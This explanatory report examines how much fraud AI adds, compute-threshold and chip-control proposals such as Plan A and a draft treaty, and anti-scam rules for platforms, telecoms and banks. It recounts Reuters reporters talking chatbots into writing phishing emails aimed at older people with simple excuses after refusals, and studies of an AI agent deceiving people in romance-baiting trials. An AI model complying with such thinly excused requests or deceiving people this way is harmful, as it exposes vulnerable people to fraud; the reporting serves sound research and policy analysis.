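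IC3 and UK Finance also classify cases differently. IC3 chooses the type of crime first and can then add an AI label to the complaint. UK Finance sorts authorised fraud into eight types of scam, such as purchase, romance or impersonation, none of which is defined by the technology used. It would therefore count a scam that used a faked video of a celebrity promoting shares as investment fraud, along with schemes run over the telephone.

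The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for unreported cases in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. This looks like the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about seven, the same factor that turns the $20.9 billion total into $148 billion. The estimate is reasonable if victims of AI-enabled scams report as often as other victims and if the FBI's label is accurate, but neither is known. Any errors in the label carry over into the larger number.

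### Would the victims have lost the money anyway?

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure the harm that AI adds. For that, one needs a comparison:

harm added by AI = losses with AI − losses that would have happened without it

A romance scammer who uses a chatbot to polish his English has committed an AI-enabled scam, but he might have taken the same savings without it. In the Arup case, the faked call seems to have caused nearly the whole loss. Most cases presumably fall somewhere between these two, and no official statistics estimate how much of the total loss AI adds.

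The long-run trend is only weak evidence that AI is driving the increase. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Losses then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. Reported losses therefore grew faster, in percentage terms, before convincing chatbots were widely available. Other causes, including cryptocurrency and the spread of scam centres, could account for much of the rise. However, losses might have levelled off after 2022 without AI.

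British losses to "CEO fraud", in which a criminal impersonates a senior executive, were only £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Impersonation of banks and the police fell to its lowest level since 2020. UK Finance credits these falls to banks' spending on prevention and to public awareness. The falls show that a new criminal tool need not lead to larger losses, but they don't show that deepfakes are harmless, because AI may have made impersonation more convincing while other changes made it less profitable. Meanwhile, losses reached a record £221.5 million for investment scams and a record £39.2 million for romance scams. These increases are consistent with software now running long conversations cheaply, but some of these frauds began years before the victims noticed, and the bank data don't measure AI use.

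Financial losses are also a poor measure of some of the harm. Extortion was the second most common type of AI-related complaint to the FBI, with 1,764 cases, but reported losses were under $3 million. Criminals can now make sexual images of someone from ordinary photographs and threaten to publish them. A teenager who receives such a threat may suffer badly even without paying anything.

### Figures from companies that sell protection

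Many of the most quoted figures on AI and fraud come from firms that profit from fear of it. In September 2026, an engineer at Surfshark, which sells privacy software, dismissed warnings of extinction from AI as "a marketing move" and contrasted them with deepfake fraud. TechRadar reported his comments in *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, which cites Surfshark's figure of $2.19 billion in global deepfake losses, including $149 million in Britain. The article gives no time period or method for either figure, and it also advertises Surfshark's new anti-scam tools.

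Surfshark's earlier totals, published in 2025, covered several years and combined incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, with cases gathered by Resemble AI, a voice-technology company. If the new total uses the same method, it is a cumulative total for publicised cases and is not comparable to an annual FBI figure. It would also miss most small frauds and include some losses based on a single news report. The British part, $149 million, looks high for one year. At recent exchange rates, it is more than the £98 million that British banks recorded in 2025 for CEO fraud and all other impersonation scams combined, although deepfaked investment advertisements could account for the difference.

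A widely repeated claim about profits may also have a commercial origin. INTERPOL announced that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable" than traditional methods, without naming a source. Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found the same ratio. Scam operations linked to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for other operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. INTERPOL may have relied on this research or reached the figure independently.

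Chainalysis's method is better than most because it relies on observed payments. According to Investment Executive, its analysts looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency. But they compared revenue, not profit, and the groups that bought AI tools may have been larger and better organised to begin with. Those groups handled 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web. Their revenue was 4.5 times as high, which could simply reflect their size. AI may have helped them grow, but a comparison made at one point in time cannot show whether it did.

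### What the experiments found

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI in a way that crime statistics cannot, because researchers decide who receives which message. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many in each group clicked a link in an email:

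- 12 per cent clicked in the control group, which received ordinary, untailored phishing emails.
- 54 per cent clicked when human experts had written a personalised email.
- 54 per cent clicked when AI had researched the recipient and written the email by itself.
- 56 per cent clicked when a person had checked and improved the AI's work.

The AI-written emails did about as well as the experts' emails, so the large gain over the control group came from personalisation. AI matters here because it can do the research for personalisation with no human effort, and it produced accurate and useful profiles for 88 per cent of the participants. But groups of about 25 people are too small to show that AI and experts are equally effective, and people who click a link may not go on to send money. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much less capable than those of 2026.

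In September 2025, Steve Stecklow and Poppy McPherson of Reuters reported on a phishing test with older people that Reuters ran with Heiding. The reporters asked six well-known chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at the elderly. The chatbots sometimes refused, but simple excuses were often enough to get them to comply. The reporters then sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. The test included no emails written by people, so it shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans. People who had been forced to work in South-East Asian scam compounds also told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT there.

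*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, provides the best evidence on long conversations. It examines romance baiting, in which a scammer builds an online relationship for weeks before suggesting an investment. In a small week-long trial, participants chatted with both human operators and an AI agent without knowing that one of them was software. They trusted the AI more, and when the chat partner finally made a harmless request, 46 per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the humans. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations, and estimated that 87 per cent of the labour consists of scripted conversation that software could take over.

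The last study is the most worrying of the three, because romance and investment scams take far more money per victim than phishing emails do. However, it measured whether people would do a harmless favour after one week, whereas a real scammer has to persuade someone to hand over their savings. The three experiments make it likely that AI raises the number of people a gang can deceive, but they don't provide a dollar estimate of the harm.

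### What AI developers see

AI companies can see what scammers type into their products, which the police cannot. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to scam centres in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages, write social media posts and invent staff for fake investment firms. OpenAI judged that they were using AI to speed up their existing methods and had not gained a new kind of attack from it. Its February 2026 report described a dating scam aimed at men in Indonesia, and accounts that posed as law firms to approach people who had already lost money to fraud.

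These cases and the Telegram bot that Anthropic's investigators found in 2025 are the most direct evidence that criminals use leading chatbots for fraud, but they are much weaker evidence of its scale. Each company sees only its own users, decides which cases to publish, and rarely knows how much a victim paid. None of them can see how criminals use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, and careful criminals have an obvious reason to prefer those.

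OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The company has an interest in that comparison, and the two uses differ in scale, because a person who pastes in a suspicious text protects one person, while a scammer can send one reply to thousands.

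## What do the proposals to restrict GPUs say?

Under the AI laws now in force in the United States and Europe, the amount of computing that went into a model determines which developers must test and report on it. These laws do not limit how many GPUs a company may own. American export controls go further by keeping the best chips from some foreign buyers. Stricter measures, such as joint American and Chinese control of all new AI chips, remain proposals.

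### Why regulators look at chips

To build a large AI model, a company needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which people in the field call compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is the easiest of these for a government to control:

- Large training runs are hard to hide. They need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
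- Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with an algorithm after publication, or with a model that people have already downloaded.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, so a law can set a clear limit.
- Very few firms make them. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

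Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate what people do with AI, as governments do with most products. Sastry and colleagues also expect rules of that kind, but give two reasons why such rules would not be enough against the worst dangers. Running a single copy of a finished model takes few chips, so regulators cannot find every computer that runs one, especially if thieves have stolen the model or its developer has published it. Some harms could also spread far beyond the place where someone used the model. For example, a person who designs a new pathogen with AI can send the design to anyone. Training is easier to supervise because it happens in a few very large buildings.

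By the same reasoning, Sastry and colleagues expect chip rules to do less about small deployments and about specialised models that are dangerous without much compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using chip controls only for risks grave enough to justify acting before anyone has done harm. Nineteen people wrote the paper, several of them at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they disagree about which controls would be desirable.

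### Laws with a compute threshold

The mildest measures attach duties to large models:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Tell the government about training runs, safety tests and security | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | These duties have applied to new models since August 2025 |
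| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, for large developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds may still buy as many GPUs as it likes. The revoked American order came closest to regulating chips, because it also made companies report any cluster that could do 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s. (The H100 is a data-centre GPU from 2022 that researchers now use as a unit for measuring AI hardware.)

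Amodei's five principles of November 2026 also do not restrict chips. Besides testing and outside evaluators, he wants the law to require a common standard for assessing risks and to keep companies from fully automating self-improvement. He proposes a waiting period before a new model helps to build later ones, and regulators could extend it, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. The rule would restrict how a company uses its GPUs for a few months, but not how many it has. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents the five principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. The laws in California and New York could therefore remain in force under his plan.

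Bernie Sanders's promised pause and ban on superintelligence would restrict what companies build, not the chips they own. The moratorium on new AI data centres that he called for earlier would affect GPUs more directly, because companies need somewhere to run thousands of chips. A pause would also need a way to detect violations, which would probably mean tracking chips, for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give. Congress has passed none of these proposals. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes a federal AI law more likely, though the White House may resist it.

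### Export controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These are the only strong chip controls that any large government enforces, and they are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of China, not to prevent extinction. Anthropic wants them tightened because it thinks the United States and its allies could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also says that such a lead would help in safety talks with Chinese experts, so the two purposes overlap.

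In January 2026, the Trump administration attached new conditions to chip sales, which the blogger Scott Alexander lists in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities as a bank would, and prove that those customers do the same with theirs. They must also vouch for physical security further down the supply chain and obtain a promise that nobody will disclose models trained on the chips without informing the American government. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker claims.

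Alexander argues that these rules caused no outcry, although some are stricter than anything in the plan he was defending. The comparison is weaker than he suggests because, as he says, the rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, and people generally accept more intrusive checks on exports to a rival than on sales at home.

### Plan A

The most detailed chip proposal so far is in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells the story of "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

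Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The two governments order the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.
2. They trace the chips already sold, using customer records and the enormous power demand of data centres. The planners think this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
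3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side can audit what the other is computing.
4. They agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together.

Eventually the chips would also contain cryptographic software that lets either government halt them. The plan allows cruder off switches until that technology is ready.

Under Plan A, companies could keep buying GPUs and selling AI services, but only from inspected buildings and below the ceiling. GPUs would not become scarce. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one participant preferred a variant that heavily restricts the chip supply and focuses less on algorithms, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

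The monitoring equipment for the whitesites does not exist yet, though Alexander thinks one to two years of work would be enough to develop it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up the development of such technology now. They are not sure that slowing AI down is wise, but they argue that an unprepared government could not do it well if it became necessary, and might resort to something cruder, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

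A larger doubt is whether two rival powers would ever agree. Reed, a columnist, writes in Semafor's *View* that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale. The planners themselves put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent, and the chance that a hidden project would reach the level of top human experts undetected at about 10 per cent. A critic writes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains at length how governments would see all the computing but contains no procedure for deciding what to do about it. Even with perfect monitoring, two governments could still disagree over whether the next model is safe.

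### The draft treaty and the limit of eight GPUs

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It too starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People, including scammers, could go on using existing AI.

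Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s cost roughly $240,000 to $320,000, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies but not home computers.

Eight of these chips are very little by the standards of the industry. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so in one year the eight chips do:

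8 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.6 million ≈ 10²³ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California, would therefore take the eight chips 10²⁶ ÷ 10²³ = 1,000 years. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s. Reaching even the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the eight chips ten years. They could train a model like GPT-3, from 2020, in about three years.

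On these numbers, nobody is going to train a frontier model on nine GPUs. A limit of eight makes sense only if much less compute may one day be enough to build a dangerous AI, or if someone might secretly combine many small clusters. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a low number because nobody knows how little compute a dangerous AI would need, which is a coherent reason if one thinks a single mistake would kill everyone. But critics of this limit are attacking one of the most extreme proposals in the field. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to leave small-scale computing alone.

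### Does the amount of compute still matter?

Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and is becoming a worse one. Better data, and improvements that take little compute after the main training run, can help a small model more than extra training compute would. A model can also improve by using more compute on each answer during inference, which the training total doesn't include.

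A later case supports her. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

It competed with the leading models of its day using a third of the European compute threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

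Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim, reply that total training compute is only a first filter. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and using it spares small companies a lot of paperwork. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and drop the requirements for harmless ones. European lawmakers also allowed for mistakes by letting the Commission change the threshold or apply the same duties to a smaller model. This is a good defence of laws that require testing and reporting, but a weaker one of a flat ban on training above a fixed threshold, because a ban has no second stage for correcting errors.

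The longer-term problem is that producing the same ability takes less and less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 1,024 in ten halvings, or less than seven years. If the trend continued and also held for small clusters, eight H100s could then do in one year what would now take them a thousand years.

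A commenter on Plan A went further and expected researchers to discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter therefore wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, and compared them with the secrecy rules that followed wartime work on radar. One of the planners replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant doubted the premise and estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that estimate is right, small clusters gain much less from new methods than the halving trend suggests, and the calculation for eight chips is too pessimistic.

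Alexander agrees that the objection limits how long any deal can last. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, nobody can verify that a rival has no hidden project, and preventing this permanently might take authoritarian measures. Plan A is meant to be complete before then, within a decade or two. On this view, chip controls could give researchers more time, but they would make people safer only if researchers used that time well.

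### Smuggling

Chips are easier to control than software, but people still smuggle them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite export controls. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

This casts some doubt on Plan A's assumption that inspectors would miss only 1.5 per cent of the world's chips. Assuming all chips are equally powerful, the 450,000 smuggled in those two years would exceed that share if they stayed hidden and the world had fewer than 30 million chips. But many of them may be in large Chinese data centres, which inspectors could find by their electricity use. Plan A also assumes that China has signed the deal, whereas smugglers today can rely on Chinese demand. China would still have a motive to hide some chips. The planners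 allow for this and think a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

American policymakers increasingly favour location verification as a remedy, and *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, examines its costs and value. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip returns an answer that no other device could produce. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Inspectors can use this to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still near Malaysia. The check does not show what the chip is computing, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline, although its failure to respond would be suspicious.

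### The end of new open-weight models

Plan A would forbid large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Such a ban is hard to avoid, because a ceiling on capabilities can't be enforced if anyone can download a model and modify it in private. The plan does not include searching for copies that people already have.

Alexander admits that this is a real loss of freedom, but thinks it may be smaller than it looks. The newest open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train, and he doubts that companies will give models away if the cost reaches $10 billion. He also expects governments to act against open-weight models anyway. In 2026, the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable until the company promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism. A developer can't add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that people have already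 downloaded.

The argument about cost is weaker than he hopes. The ban only has an effect if some company would otherwise release such a model, and in that case it takes away something people want. As a substitute, Plan A would require companies to publish their research methods, so that any firm with enough compute could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. That could prevent a monopoly, but it would not help a hospital or a university that wants to run a model on its own machines and keep its data private.

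### Surveillance and power

The most serious objection is that whoever controlled the world's compute would have enormous power over people and, at a time when democracies are weakening, could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. thedavidsj, who has advised the American government on chip export controls, makes this argument in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, which predates Plan A. He objects to the common claim that humanity must choose between a reckless race and a harmless delay. He thinks permanent authoritarian rule could plausibly be worse than extinction, and that the controls may well create more risk than they remove.

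He also rejects the usual comparison with uranium. Uranium has two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have thousands of uses, and someone has to look at what the user is doing to tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one. He spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He still thinks some export controls and customer checks are justified.

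Alexander instead compares AI chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and keep records, which annoys doctors and patients but has not produced a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, though an expert he consulted thought it would start from the 20th. He makes clear that these figures are impressions.

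An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so laptops don't contain them. Linking ordinary devices together works badly, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that AI chips are "omni-use", only somewhat better versions of hardware that billions of people own. Another reader replied that a law could set the limit far enough above consumer products to avoid confusion. The one case in which Plan A might restrict consumer devices is if their production were heading towards twice its current level. Governments might then impose a cap-and-trade system until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI.

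Alexander is persuasive about laptops but much less so about government power. An off switch for the world's AI chips would give a government control over a technology that the rest of the economy may come to depend on, whereas inspecting a Xanax factory gives it no such control. Plan A divides the switch between two governments, which prevents either from using AI freely against the other's wishes but offers less protection to a citizen whom both want to silence.

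The effect on privacy depends on how the monitoring works. A data centre could prove that it runs approved software without revealing users' conversations, and Plan A would forbid companies to store ordinary consumers' conversations. But Plan A also relies on monitoring how people use finished models, to catch anyone who secretly uses them for AI research. This comes close to the inspection that thedavidsj fears, even if nobody keeps the records. Alexander answers that AI companies already read suspicious conversations. He mentions that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a man to the police before he carried out a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. The case shows that some surveillance exists without Plan A, but not that governments should be given more of it.

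His better argument is that if nobody slows the race, one company, or the government that takes it over, will probably end up with most of the power that advanced AI brings. Plan A is meant to spread that power among several countries and many firms. Someone who fears dictatorship therefore has to compare the danger from the controls with the danger from an unrestricted race, and which is worse depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is decades away, the controls create a risk of dictatorship now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

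Alexander does not expect governments to adopt the plan before 2028 or 2029, when he thinks the threat will be obvious. He concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it. A government newly frightened into acting would have good reason to do so.

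## Would restricting GPUs reduce scams, and what would?

Restricting GPUs would do very little to reduce scams, because scammers need little computing power. The critics are right about this, and the more careful supporters of chip rules agree that harms from the use of AI need other laws. Fraud is easier to stop at the businesses criminals depend on: the platforms that run their adverts, the companies that carry their calls and the banks that send the money.

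### How much computing a scam takes

For each token, about three-quarters of an English word, a language model uses every parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Suppose a gang uses a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, to write a million messages of 500 tokens each:

2 × 8 billion × 500 × 1 million = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

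California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 12.5 million times as large. To put these numbers on a human scale, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, does 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate:

| Task | FLOP | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a million messages of 500 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 hours |
| Write a million chat replies, rereading 10,000 tokens of conversation before each | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 6 days |
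| Train a model at the draft treaty's monitoring threshold | 10²² | 1 year |
| Train a model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10,000 years |

A GPU runs well below full speed when generating text, but even at a tenth of full speed, one A100 would finish the million messages in three days. Heim and Koessler assume that the faster H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At that price and a tenth of its full speed, an H100 would generate the messages for about $40.

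Even the strictest proposals would leave scammers enough chips to operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow eight. A model running on eight H100s at a tenth of their top speed could write about 8.5 million messages a day, so the number of people to contact would limit a gang before the number of chips did.

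The models would remain available too. Compute thresholds don't affect small models that people have already downloaded, Plan A includes no search for existing copies, and the draft treaty would let people keep using current AI.

Chip rules could still make computing more expensive for everyone, including scammers. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent, and says the price of running AI falls by about 98 per cent a year. Adding a few per cent to the price of a $40 job would not put scammers out of business.

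### Rules that could catch some scammers

Some proposals that often accompany chip limits would affect fraud a little more, such as making cloud companies check the identity of anyone who rents GPUs. A scammer would then need a false or borrowed identity, and the police would have a record to follow. But banks already check their customers, and gangs get round that by using other people's accounts. Someone who needs only one GPU can also buy a gaming computer. Cloud companies couldn't recognise fraud from the amount of computing either, since a million scam messages take about as much as a million replies from a shop's chatbot. Identity checks would probably help with some investigations without making scams noticeably rarer.

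Abuse monitoring by developers of closed models, which run only on the company's servers, could do more to reduce scams. OpenAI and Anthropic already ban scammers they find, but the larger gap seems to be in voice cloning. Consumer Reports tested six free or cheap voice-cloning products and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs and three other voice companies whether they confirm that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, how many offenders they catch, and whether banned users can return under new accounts (Biometric Update, *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, 2026).

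Checks like these would stop careless scammers, but skilled ones could move to open-weight voice software. A compute threshold would probably not cover the voice companies, because a voice model takes far less computing to train than a frontier chatbot. Plan A might make this kind of investigation harder. Alexander welcomes its ban on storing consumers' conversations as a gain for privacy, but company investigators rely on stored conversations to connect a gang's accounts. Companies could still scan messages as they arrive.

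Limits on future open-weight models are the only part of the chip plans that might reduce scams much, though only later. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. A criminal with a private copy of such a model could use it to break into email accounts, which is how business email compromise usually starts, or to run an entire fraud with no developer watching. If governments stopped new releases in 2030, as Plan A proposes, scammers would keep the models already published but get no further improvements. This would hardly affect their ability to write convincing messages, since 2024 models already matched human experts in a small phishing experiment. It would have more effect on hacking and on software that manages a whole campaign.

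The FBI's figures roughly indicate the most that any AI rule could achieve. If a rule had prevented every loss in complaints mentioning AI, and had no other effect, almost 96 per cent of the losses reported in 2025 would still have occurred. Even if AI's true share of losses is several times higher than the complaints suggest, most of the money would probably still be lost to fraud that needs no AI.

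### Adverts, calls and texts

A scammer has to reach a victim, win their trust, receive the money and move it out of reach. AI has mainly made winning trust cheaper. The other steps still depend on companies that governments can regulate, whatever software wrote the message. Australia's new anti-scam law takes this approach. Mondaq's *Stage 1 Of The Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains that the law defines a scam by deception and the loss or harm that would follow. A cloned voice and a forged letter therefore fall under the same rule.

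Online advertising is the second most common way for fraudsters to reach victims in Britain, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has drafted almost 40 measures for the largest platforms and search engines. These companies would have to confirm that advertisers represent the businesses they claim to, check that sellers of financial products have permission to trade, and test their own AI advertising tools for misuse. Ofcom could fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, for breaches. But Ofcom doesn't expect to publish the final version until 2027, and the measures cover only paid adverts, so the checks wouldn't apply to a romance scammer with a free profile.

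The American equivalent is the SCAM Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in February 2026. Platforms would have to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers' identities, and the FTC and state attorneys general could take action against those that failed, according to Biometric Update's *Bipartisan bill to tackle social media scam ads introduced in US Senate*. Consumer Reports supports the bill and cites a Reuters investigation into internal Meta documents, in which staff estimated that Meta's services showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day in 2024 and that the company failed to follow up 96 per cent of valid fraud reports. Meta disputes estimates that a large share of its revenue comes from such adverts. If the staff estimates are even roughly right, acting on the reports platforms already receive would probably prevent more fraud than any limit on chips.

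Telephone companies also stand between criminals and victims. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent before using one in a robocall. A few weeks earlier, robocalls using a clone of President Biden's voice had told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, later agreed to pay $1 million, according to Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception*.

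The settlement depended on caller authentication, not on the new ruling. The company where a call originates must use a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the FCC found that Lingo had vouched for these calls without proper checks. Authentication is probably more useful against fraud than the ruling. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to steal bail money is already committing a serious crime and won't ask for consent, whereas a telephone company has a licence and assets to lose. But authentication can't show that the caller is honest or that the voice is real. Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2024 ruling reduced voice-clone fraud.

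Australia shows how hard it is to tell whether a measure has reduced scams. Since 1 July 2026, phones there have marked texts from unregistered brand names as "unverified". But reports of text-message scams had already fallen by 62 per cent, from 77,365 to 29,058, before the labels appeared. VietnamPlus' *Australia triển khai "lá chắn" mới chống tin nhắn lừa đảo* (2026) attributes the fall to growing public awareness. Telephone companies had also blocked more than 153 million scam texts in the first half of the year, and some scammers may have moved to messaging apps. British rules that take effect in 2027 have the same gap. They will require operators to limit bulk texts from pay-as-you-go SIM cards and block known scam messages, but they don't cover WhatsApp, according to PYMNTS's *Ofcom Announces New Rules to Combat Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026).

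### The bank transfer

Almost every large scam needs a payment, and a bank can stop that payment even if the victim fully believes the scammer. In the Singapore deepfake case, the police recovered the first transfer because the finance director alerted the bank in time. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days, which gives the customer time to call the relative or colleague the scammer claimed to be.

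Britain also introduced the strongest reimbursement rule that month. A bank must normally refund up to £85,000 to a customer whom a fraudster tricked into making a transfer, and it recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money. The receiving bank holds the criminal's account but previously had little reason to look closely at it, and sharing the cost gives it one. The rule covers only domestic transfers by individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not have helped Arup. Banks can refuse customers who were grossly negligent.

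The rule works well for victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote it, reported that banks returned 86 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases during the first three months. Its effect on fraud itself is much less clear. Losses to authorised push payment fraud, counted before any refund, rose by 19 per cent in 2025, the first full year of the rule. They might have risen faster without it, but so far the rule has mostly moved the losses from victims to banks.

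The European Union has been more cautious. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new payment rules. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, and could recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This would give platforms a financial reason to act on reports of fraud. It is too early to tell how either measure has affected losses.

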